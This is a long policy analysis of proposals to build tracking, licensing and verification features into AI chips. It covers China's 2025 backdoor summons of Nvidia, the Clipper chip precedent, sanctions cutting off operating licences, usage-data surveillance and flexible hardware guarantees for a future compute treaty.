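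IFP proposes that a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists support work on technical AI verification, rather than leaving it to export enforcement. IFP's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people in the world do this work. The consortium would fund prototypes and provide hardware for testing, and an ideal cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars. In one proposed competition, teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, describe the goal as agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI, a dedicated team would do the verification work and seek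 international collaboration on standards.

Both plans would prepare for an agreement without testing the features on foreign customers first, but neither alone would put them into large numbers of chips. Supporters of the staged approach could reasonably combine them, using public money to develop treaty hardware and using export rules to get chipmakers to install it.

### What the argument assumes

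Starting with export control makes sense as preparation for licensing or a treaty only if several things are true:

- Export rules lead to technical features in chips, and not only to audits and inventories.
- The features reach American data centres as well as foreign ones, and a treaty can also cover older chips and those of Chinese manufacturers.
- Hardware that catches smugglers can become strong enough to resist a government, or governments can make up the difference with inspections and intelligence.
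- Rival governments would accept an American design in an emergency, despite Chinese suspicions of backdoors, and keep accepting it until a successor was ready.
- Washington would let others inspect American developers and would share control of the system when the time came.
- The United States and the chipmakers would not use the features in the meantime in ways that made foreign owners refuse or disable them.

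## The case that a unilateral origin makes the features unacceptable for treaties

The staged approach works best if China and other rivals still have American chips when treaty talks begin, and still trust those chips enough to accept evidence from them. Critics doubt both. Chinese officials first encountered chip tracking as a way to keep chips out of China. If American negotiators later offered the same feature as a neutral way to verify a treaty, those officials would probably assume it still served its old purpose. In the meantime Chinese companies would have bought or built chips without the feature, so few chips in China would have it.

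This argument combines three claims, and each calls for a different remedy:

- Chinese officials distrust the device, because it may do something that its maker has not disclosed. Open designs and inspections of sample chips could reduce this worry.
- They distrust the operator, meaning whoever runs the landmark servers or holds the root key. This worry remains even if everyone agrees on what the chip does, much as American espionage through UN weapons inspections damaged trust in them in Iraq. A different operator might help.
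- Chinese buyers switch to other suppliers, for whatever reason. Neither an open design nor a new operator would put the feature into chips that those suppliers have already sold.

Substitution also limits how far a feature can spread. Suppose again that owners retire a random quarter of their chips each year, but that only 30% of the new chips in China have the feature. After t years, the share of the Chinese fleet with the feature is 0.3 × (1 − 0.75ᵗ). This share reaches 27% after eight years and never passes 30%, so inspectors would need another way to check most of the fleet.

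### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security controls. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits, as Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) explained. The US government had nevertheless banned its sale in April and agreed to allow it again only about two weeks before the summons.

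The CAC gave two grounds, quoted by TRT World: American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "mature". Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material.

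Neither ground is evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. Congress had not passed the tracking proposal, and a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product. The CAC published no technical findings with the summons. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, said in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) that summoning a company over security concerns was normal international practice. He has a point, since the United States has shut Huawei out of its telephone networks over similar fears.

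Still, the episode helps the critics' case, because an American proposal alone gave the Chinese regulator a public reason for suspicion long before any chip had the feature.

### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors giving anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). On 5 August it published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reported that the company urged American policymakers to give up such ideas.

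Nvidia argued that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It did not object to diagnostic software that ran with customers' "knowledge and consent", and Fleet Intelligence fitted that description until Nvidia required some foreign customers to use it.

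The post could not prove its claim to a suspicious buyer, who has only the maker's word that a chip contains nothing hidden. It also said little about openly disclosed location checks, which are neither secret backdoors nor kill switches. Later reports may have made the denial less convincing. Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could certainly meet the bill's tracking requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Being able to add tracking is not the same as having a backdoor, but the difference may not reassure a regulator in Beijing.

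### The Clipper chip

Nvidia and Chinese state media compare controls built into AI chips to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it, mainly for telephones. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold part of a copy. Investigators with legal authority could combine the parts to decrypt a suspect's calls. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip.

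In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the Clipper chip. Every call carried a data field that investigators needed for decryption, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the field was genuine. A random forgery would pass about once in 65,536 attempts, so a user could keep trying until one passed, then make encrypted calls that investigators could not read. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

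*Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gets several details wrong. It says that the US government wanted Clipper in all electronic devices and that the Chip Security Act includes a remote kill switch. Infobae notes that the act does not include one. CGTN also cites a Reuters report on trackers in shipments of American servers, and describes them as small components often embedded in the hardware. According to Windows Central's *We don't install secret tracking devices in our products*, American officials typically hid the trackers in the packaging and used them for shipments at high risk of diversion to China. Nvidia's account of Clipper is also a little misleading, because it warns of malicious outsiders tampering with the system, whereas the flaw Blaze found let users escape surveillance.

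Even so, Clipper is a good example of distrust of an operator, because the government openly said it would hold the keys and buyers didn't have to discover a hidden function before rejecting it. The comparison is weaker in two other respects. Clipper exposed what people said, while a location check reveals only roughly where a chip is. Buyers who rejected Clipper could also easily use other encryption or none, while a company that rejects Nvidia's chips may have to accept much slower ones.

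### Purchase limits and continuing demand

After the summons, Chinese authorities went further and discouraged purchases. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. In November Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

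Sales stayed low in 2026 even though Washington had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence. He thought orders were low because China was trying to build its own chips, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. By then Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

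Many Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's chips. Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that involved restricted Nvidia processors. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the buyers included universities, state-owned engineering groups and ventures with local government backing, though some of the projects were only plans. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* cites a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, which said that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the conditions the US government planned to attach to H200 sales. These companies were apparently willing to bargain over American conditions to get the chips.

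The orders are some evidence against deep distrust of American hardware, but they do not show that Chinese buyers would accept compulsory tracking, because none of these chips came with it.

### Reactions to the rules of November 2026

The American measures of November 2026 let us roughly compare how Beijing responds to losing access to chips with how it responds to tracking. China's foreign ministry called the Commerce Department's 16 November rules on chip rentals and exports "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

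Two weeks later Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for foreign neoclouds, and Beijing does not appear to have responded publicly in the following days. The nearest comment came on 3 December, when the foreign ministry, asked about smuggled Nvidia chips, said it did not know the details and that its position had not changed (Hindustan Times, *China says ‘not aware of specifics’ after Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips*).

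This suggests that Beijing minds losing chips more than it minds tracking, but differences between the two cases weaken the comparison. The Commerce rule came from a government and directly affected Chinese companies, while Nvidia's announcement was a company policy for data centres in other countries, so Beijing may have seen no need to comment. The phrase "long-arm jurisdiction" is also an objection to American power over what happens abroad, and tracking by an American company would extend that power.

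### ITAR-free satellites

An older case shows that American controls can drive buyers to other suppliers even when the buyers don't distrust the device itself. In 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its munitions list, after American companies had given China technical help following rocket failures. This put the satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and foreign buyers then needed State Department approval even for many parts. The European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded by building "ITAR-free" satellites, which it advertised as containing no parts covered by those rules. Chinese rockets launched several of them.

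American manufacturers lost market share in the following years and blamed the regulations. Estimates of the loss vary widely depending on the years and measure used. The market is small, so a few large orders can change a country's share considerably. The telecoms slump after 2000 and better European products may also have contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to ITAR.

The satellites contained no American tracker. Their buyers wanted to avoid American licensing and the delays it could cause, so the case supports the claim about substitution but isn't evidence of distrust of a device. Substitution can also be difficult. In 2013 Thales Alenia gave up the ITAR-free line after learning that some of its American parts had been under ITAR all along. A chipmaker trying to avoid American controls would face a similar problem if it depended on American design software or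 manufacturing equipment.

### Distrust or industrial policy

Beijing's refusals do not show how much tracking mattered, because China also wants its own chip industry. A government that wanted to help domestic chipmakers would discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips even if it believed the company's denial, and could cite security concerns as a respectable reason. The reported order to state-funded data centres fits this explanation well, because it covered foreign AI chips whether or not they had tracking.

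Frequent changes in American policy give Chinese companies another reason to switch suppliers, even if they trust the hardware and have no patriotic motive. Within 20 months Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, approved the H200 and then tightened the rules on renting chips abroad. When the rental rule came out, shares in Semiconductor Manufacturing International, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9% as investors bet on demand for domestic chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

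Several observations would help to separate distrust of tracking from industrial policy:

| What to observe | If distrust of tracking matters most | If industrial policy matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar foreign chips, only one with tracking | Beijing limits the tracked chip | Beijing limits both |
| The order in which limits appear | Sensitive users come first, even where domestic chips are poor | Limits follow improvements in domestic chips |
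| Buyers in countries with no AI chip industry | They avoid tracked chips at the same price | They buy tracked chips |
| An offer of open designs and a neutral verifier | Beijing eases its limits | Beijing keeps its limits |

Buyers in other countries would probably give the clearest answer, because their governments have no domestic AI chips to protect. The Chip Security Act might allow a useful comparison if Commerce accepted audits from some cloud companies and required timed replies from others. Researchers could then see whether customers moved to the companies with audits. They would have to account for Nvidia's favoured treatment of its partners, since a customer may accept tracking only to get scarce chips sooner.

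The answer matters most to people who design the features. If distrust is the main cause, a more open design or a different operator might keep American chips in Chinese data centres. If industrial policy is the main cause, China will replace those chips whatever the design, and a treaty will need features in Chinese chips too.

### From refusing chips to refusing a treaty

A government that refuses to buy tracked chips might still accept monitoring under a treaty, because it could check on American developers in return. Tracked chips in American data centres would help China do this even if its own data centres had none.

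But Beijing would then have another reason to distrust the operator. Besides fearing that Washington could track or disable Chinese chips, it would fear that Washington could get the root key's holder to approve false identities for American chips. Switching to domestic chips would protect China only from the first danger.

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but public accounts do not show them discussing this problem. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a communication channel for incidents. Before their next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). At that meeting, on 19 November, Xi called for AI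 to remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, but it is unclear whether verification came up in that round.

Outside experts expect modest results from US-China AI talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. An incident-reporting channel does not need chip features. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to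 expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. If negotiators separate the two, a verification tool that began as an export control would be awkward to propose in the AI talks because it would reintroduce the chip dispute.

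An acceptable operator would also be hard to find. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Xi has also promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which Chinese officials have said could be based in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. His administration would therefore probably reject the kind of international operator that Beijing says it prefers.

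## The case that the powers will spread to sanctions, surveillance and commercial use

Others besides Beijing distrust whoever operates the chip features. A cloud company in Malaysia or a university in Brazil may not object to export control but still worry about what else Washington or Nvidia will do with a feature once it is in the chip. Critics who share this worry think people will find new uses for a capability simply because it exists, whatever its designers intended.

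### Vipra's critique and the industry's

Jai Vipra made this argument in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, published in *St Antony's International Review* in 2024. Her example of function creep is facial recognition, which police may adopt to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. She expects something similar with chips. Effective controls, she argues, would let a government monitor and shut down any computing it found "inconvenient or dangerous", perhaps including that of ordinary businesses if the state favoured certain companies.

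Vipra points out that temporary licences also give vendors the power to decide how customers use hardware they have already bought. She compares this to digital rights management, the software locks on films and music that made it hard for customers to switch providers. She suspects that chip controls might end up mainly protecting commercial intellectual property.

She argues that the powers could spread even if the export controls fail. If the restrictions drive China to build its own chips, they will no longer constrain China, but everyone else will still own hardware that somebody can monitor or switch off. She also thinks people must resist before the features arrive, because dissident programmers can write an alternative to software they dislike but cannot build an advanced chip factory.

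Vipra shows what such controls would make possible, but not what is likely. Police who run facial recognition can search for a new target the same day, but a vendor whose chips only support location checks would have to write new firmware and get owners to install it before it could disable them.

Industry critics worry more about security and cost. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist, warned that a tracking system could reveal sensitive sites to attackers, and that law-abiding companies would bear the costs while smugglers found ways around it. Hoefer would rather have officials watch who buys chips and how they use them, and monitor cloud companies more closely. Such monitoring would probably reveal far more about customers than a location check. In November 2026, industry executives said that compulsory tracking would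 discourage export deals of every kind, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

### How a sanctions listing could reach chips already sold

Sanctions may be the easiest new use because they would need no new decision about chips. The United States keeps two main lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that generally cannot receive controlled American goods, software or technology without a licence. The Treasury's list of blocked persons is stricter because Americans generally may not deal with anyone on it, and that includes providing services as well as goods.

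Both lists mainly restrict future dealings. If Washington lists a company that lawfully bought AI chips two years ago, the chips stay in the company's racks and keep working. What happens next depends on how much they need from the vendor:

1. The vendor finds the company's name on the list and stops new shipments.
2. It stops supplying updates, apart perhaps from software that anyone can download. The chips continue to run their existing firmware, including any security flaws.
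3. If the company is on the Treasury's list, the vendor probably has to end services such as attestation. The chips can still sign reports, but a verifier can no longer ask the vendor for current fingerprints or check whether a certificate is still valid. Tenants who rely on confidential computing may leave.
4. If the chips need operating licences, the vendor stops renewing them. Each chip stops or slows down when its current licence expires.

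The last step turns a ban on supplying a company into a way to disable what it already owns. In the best-known cases of makers disabling tractors, trains and solar inverters, someone had to intend that result, but here the vendor would only be obeying a general rule against supplying a listed company. Commerce's rules already point in this direction. In December 2024 the department clarified that software keys that unlock hardware or renew permission to use it fall under the same export controls as the hardware.

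| After the listing | Location reporting only | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Continues | Stops or slows down when the licence expires |
| What Washington gains | Knowledge of roughly where the chips are | Power over whether they run |
| What the owner can do | Disconnect the reporting software | Negotiate, or try to defeat the licence |
| If the listing was a mistake | The owner has lost little | The vendor can renew the licence, but the owner has lost the computing time |

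Sanctions could weaken location reporting. Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence as a service, so it might need the Treasury's permission to keep providing it to a blocked customer. If Nvidia didn't get permission, officials could lose track of the chips when they most wanted to monitor them.

Nvidia's contracts already allow something like revocation. Its February 2025 driver licence requires users to obey American export and sanctions law, and it ends automatically and without notice if they break any of its terms. They must then stop using the driver, which the GPU needs to work, and destroy their copies. In practice, the driver keeps running, but an operating licence would let the vendor enforce such a clause without the owner's cooperation.

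### One sanctioned tenant among 8,000 chips

Putting a tenant on a sanctions list could do more damage than listing an owner, because tenants share hardware. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company owns 8,000 chips with 30-day operating licences. The expiry dates are spread evenly over the month, and each chip renews its licence on the day it expires. The Treasury then blocks a tenant that rents 800 of the chips. The cloud company and its other tenants are not on any sanctions list.

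In the simplest outcome, the cloud company closes the tenant's account within hours and the vendor keeps renewing every licence. The threat of sanctions against the cloud company might be enough to make it close the account, even without operating licences.

If the cloud company delays or refuses, the vendor has a problem, because each licence names a chip and not the tenant using it. If the vendor blocks only the tenant's 800 chips, the cloud company can move the tenant's work to others. A vendor afraid of penalties might therefore stop renewing all 8,000 licences until it has proof that the tenant has gone. The results would be:

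- **Delay.** About 267 chips would stop each day, and the tenant's original 800 would last 15 days on average. But the cloud company could keep moving the tenant to the chips with the latest expiry dates. The tenant would then have 800 working chips for 27 days, while the other tenants ran out first.
- **Harm to others.** Another tenant's training run on 1,000 chips would lose about 33 of them on the first day, and would probably have to stop and restart on fewer chips. If the vendor took 45 days to accept the proof, each chip would be idle for 30 days on average. The other tenants' 7,200 chips would lose 216,000 days of computing, worth about $10.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.
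- **Lack of a remedy.** The other tenants have contracts with the cloud company, not with the vendor, and those contracts may excuse interruptions caused by sanctions. They could ask the Treasury for special permission, but they could not appeal against a listing that does not name them.

The cloud company might sue the vendor, but Nvidia's driver licence limits Nvidia's total liability to $5. A user who takes part in a lawsuit over the software also loses the right to use it. An operating licence might have better terms, especially for a customer large enough to bargain, but these are Nvidia's defaults.

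Shorter licences would stop a sanctioned owner's chips sooner, but would make failures of the server that issues licences more disruptive. If a licence lasts L days, the owner's chips keep running for L/2 days on average after the sanctions take effect. If the server fails for D days, a share D/L of all chips will stop, up to the whole fleet. A three-day failure would stop 10% of chips with 30-day licences and every chip with a one-day licence. Letting chips renew early would protect them from short failures, but would also let a sanctioned owner's chips run longer.

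The Treasury often allows a period for winding down business with a newly blocked company, and a law on operating licences could require the same. The law could also require the vendor to keep renewing licences while the cloud company removed a tenant. Such rules would prevent most of the harm in this example, but somebody would have to write them before the first listing.

### Foster's plan to move from tracking to disabling

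The worked example may soon become real. In May 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Bill Foster, who later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wanted rules to track exported chips and to stop chips from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The article said the boot restriction would be harder to build than tracking, and the Act covers only tracking.

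In November 2026 Foster said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and each chip could connect only after its licence passed a check, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

This follows the sequence critics predict. Location checks would find smuggled chips that nobody could stop, and supporters of the next bill could cite those chips as a reason to pass it. This is still not function creep in Koops's sense, because Foster announced both aims at the start and Congress would have to vote on the second.

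The timing also has more to do with scandal than with evidence of how well tracking works. Jensen Huang had just resigned temporarily over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. Foster expected "a lot of political pressure, in the wake of everything that's happened" for companies to verify locations properly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). His party had also won control of both chambers of Congress that month, which improves the bill's chances.

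Other supporters describe a narrower purpose. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that exported chips should have tags "so we can tell what country it goes to" (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The scope of Foster's bill, once published, will show how far he wants to go beyond this. His 2025 plan concerned the terms of export licences, but the November accounts describe licences for advanced GPUs in general. If the bill also covered American data centres, it would introduce domestic licensing. It would also matter whether a sanctions listing alone could block a licence renewal, and whether the owner would get notice and a hearing.

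### What location, power and utilisation data reveal

Surveillance doesn't require the ability to disable chips, so it could start with the features that already exist. Location is probably the least revealing data, because an observer learns little from knowing that a chip is within 50 miles of a data centre that advertises its address. But a defence ministry that has quietly rented a building would be more worried about revealing where its chips are. A record of every chip would also show how quickly each country or company was adding computing power.

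Power and utilisation data reveal more about what a customer is doing. GPUs training a model tend to run near full power for weeks, while the power use of GPUs answering users' requests tends to rise and fall with users' daily activity. An observer could therefore often tell when a company began and finished a training run, and whether it had to restart.

The observer could also estimate the size of the run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their efficiency and the time. Suppose that 8,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 60 days at 40% of their peak:

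8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about a sixth of the reporting threshold in the revoked Executive Order 14110. The usual utilisation figure shows only how much of the time a GPU was busy, so the observer would have to guess the efficiency. But if the true efficiency were between 30% and 50%, the estimate would be wrong by no more than a third. Competitors would find such an estimate useful, and Nvidia supplies rival AI developers and owns stakes in some of them.

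None of these readings identifies a tenant or a model. For that, the observer needs the cloud company's customer records. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the Commerce rule of November 2026 requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents computing power equivalent to more than about 760 H100s to companies based in China and certain other countries. Exporters must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in those countries owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, Commerce will presume that the exporter knew the sale needed a licence.

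Nvidia could therefore end up with both usage data and information about tenants' owners for the same data centres. Together, these might show fairly well who was computing, where and how much. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia is also creating a post of vice president for global intelligence and national security, whose team will include people with government experience and will assess the risks posed by customers. The combined records would clearly be useful for those assessments.

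The November rule also contains something close to function creep as Koops defines it. An older rule restricts exports of AI hardware "for an entity" based in China. Commerce now says that this "is not, and has never been" limited to the companies that receive the hardware, and that it also covers a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power from abroad. The department advises exporters who broke the rule by reading it more narrowly to report themselves. Commerce may be right about the wording, but for those exporters the rule has expanded, even though the department says it has not changed.

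### The reply from the Act's supporters

Supporters of the Chip Security Act think critics confuse location checks with much more powerful tools. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that timed replies locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and run separately from the customer's work. They reveal nothing about the model or its data, and a chip moved to a forbidden country keeps running at full speed. The advocacy group adds that companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

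The group also argues that vendors and operators already collect data more sensitive than a chip's approximate location. They monitor each GPU's temperature and power use, and the group concedes that patterns in power use could reveal training schedules. If customers accept this monitoring for commercial reasons, the group sees little harm in recording approximate location for national security.

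The supporters are right that timed replies alone would not let a vendor carry out the revocation in the example above. The Act also does not order anyone to build operating licences, although its kill-switch clause leaves the Commerce Department room to require them later. The supporters' assurance that the data would stay with companies is less convincing, because the June amendment would let Commerce keep its own record of each covered chip's location and end user.

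The comparison with existing data collection also supports the critics' case. Customers agreed to share temperature and power readings so that their machines would run well. The critics fear that somebody will use such data for another purpose, which becomes easier as vendors hold more of it.

The group's best argument may be that buyers would be worse off without tracking. If officials cannot tell where chips go, they have to block sales to whole regions where smuggling is common. With tracking, they could allow more exports to honest customers. So far, buyers in Southeast Asia have faced both tracking and new licence requirements, though Commerce might relax the licence requirements once tracking has been shown to work.

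### Nvidia's restrictions on its own customers

Vipra's warning about commercial control is the easiest to test, because Nvidia has restricted how customers use its GPUs for years. Customers who bought its GeForce gaming cards owned the card, but an older licence only gave them permission to use the driver. In 2017 Nvidia used the licence to ban the driver from data centres, except for blockchain processing. TweakTown expected the ban to force data centres to buy Nvidia's much more expensive professional cards. The February 2025 driver licence keeps the ban and no longer exempts blockchain processing.

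Nothing in the card enforces this ban. A location check accurate to 50 miles could not show whether the card was in a data centre or a home, though an inventory of the server around it might. The driver licence also requires users to give Nvidia any information it reasonably requests to check their compliance, and software like Fleet Intelligence could supply that automatically. If the card needed an operating licence to run, Nvidia could then refuse to renew it for a card in the wrong place. Customers already depend on renewals for some products, since Nvidia licenses its enterprise software for fixed terms in return for fees (Nvidia, 2026).

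Nvidia has also restricted a particular use by technical means. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect the calculations used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halve the mining speed. Miners could buy a separate product with no graphics functions. The security company Sophos compared the limiter to an openly announced denial-of-service attack on software that the card's owner had chosen to run.

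PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reported that Nvidia said it would not slow down cards it had already sold. But its Ethereum mining limiter showed how much a driver can change after a sale. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported that in March Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limiter from some cards, and that a later version restored it.

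These cases show that Nvidia has the means and a commercial motive to control how customers use its chips. They are weaker evidence of function creep, because Nvidia built the restrictions for its own business rather than borrowing them from a government programme. The restrictions also do not always last. Nvidia dropped the mining limiter in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. But the data-centre ban, which protects sales of more expensive products, was still in the driver licence more than seven years after Nvidia introduced it.

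## One programmable platform or separate single-purpose mechanisms

Critics such as Vipra fear that whoever controls a chip feature will later use it for something its buyers never accepted. To prevent this, engineers could build a programmable platform, whose rules can change after sale, and make the chip accept only changes that several parties have signed. Or they could build purpose-bound mechanisms, each able to do only one job, under rules that nobody can change.

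### The parts of the programmable design

The most detailed plan for a programmable platform is the flexible guarantee, the sealed enclosure with a second processor. Its designers hope governments would adopt it after an AI emergency. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain how engineers could build it in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

The second processor, which Petrie and Aarne call the guarantee processor, sits beside the AI chip and checks its work against the current rules. Its makers would publish the design so that outsiders could compare it with scans of processors picked at random. The guarantee processor could be far slower than the AI chip because it would recompute only a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 main processing units in a Blackwell GPU.

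The guarantee processor monitors the chip's work through an interlock, a component on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the chip. The interlock can read this traffic, block it, or encrypt it so that only approved chips can use it. On existing servers, a modified network card could serve as the interlock. It could read the traffic between an H100 and the wider network, which reaches up to 128 GB per second, but not the roughly 3,000 GB per second that the chip exchanges with its own memory. The card could also request copies of the memory's contents, though a sophisticated owner might be able to fake them.

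The enclosure protects all of this from the owner. Cutting or drilling through its walls changes the electrical properties of a wire mesh inside them. Battery-powered sensors then erase the secret keys or destroy the chip, for example with a surge of voltage. The sensors are separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the destruction remotely. But the enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat, which makes it hard to seal. Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably break into the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per chip.

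The guarantee processor installs new rules only if enough approved parties have signed them. An owner might prefer to keep the old rules, so the chip would also need an operating licence that states the oldest version it may run. A secure data centre could receive these licences over a one-way link, without sending anything out.

### From an export condition to a treaty limit

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys such a chip with one rule installed, which lets it run only near an approved landmark server. The guarantee processor can time the server's replies itself and report only that the chip is in a permitted location. Some years later, the United States and China agree to limit training runs to 10²⁶ operations. The approved parties sign an update that replaces the location rule with the new limit, and the cloud company installs it without opening any of its own servers.

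The chips now have to count together, because thousands of them take part in each run. Petrie and Aarne propose a method that works roughly like this:

1. Each chip restarts with an empty memory, and its interlock gives it a new identity and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another, the interlock attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data and how many operations each has done.
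3. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is in both logs, it keeps the higher count.
4. The log's total is the most computation that could have gone into the data. When it reaches 10²⁶, the interlocks stop the run.

Logging each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. If chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, a single running total on A would reach 5,000 because it would count A's 2,000 operations twice. The log gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million chips would be about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

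A developer could try to evade the limit by stopping a run near it and loading the partly trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require the developer either to have an auditor vouch for outside data or to wait about three months before using it. They calculate that a developer who chained runs together this way would then need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations.

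### The designers' case for flexibility

The designers' main argument is that nobody can yet know what rules a treaty will need. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set the goal of letting decision-makers change the rules "without retooling the hardware". If governments later cared more about safety tests than about the size of training runs, an update to chips already in use could require those tests.

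They also argue that checks on the chip protect privacy. A developer could prove that a run stayed below the limit without revealing its exact size, the model or the data. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a longer report from the same month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) promise that the chip would never send information to an authority without its owner's permission. The memo gofurther, claiming that if chips enforced the rules themselves, there would be no need for chip registries, location checks or human inspections. That would eliminate much of the data that critics of surveillance worry about.

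By April 2025 the designers had backed away from the memo's claim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that early devices would probably need occasional inspections, because nobody could yet justify complete trust in their software and enclosures. Inspectors would need a registry of the devices' owners and locations. The designers also concede that a chip cannot check compliance with every rule that governments might want. For example, when someone uses a chip to search for flaws in a program, the chip cannot detect whether they intend to repair or exploit them.

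The privacy argument is therefore convincing for simple quantities such as operation counts, but weaker for rules about safety or intent. If the first platforms also enforced rules, they would combine a registry of chips with the power to stop those chips, which is close to what the critics fear.

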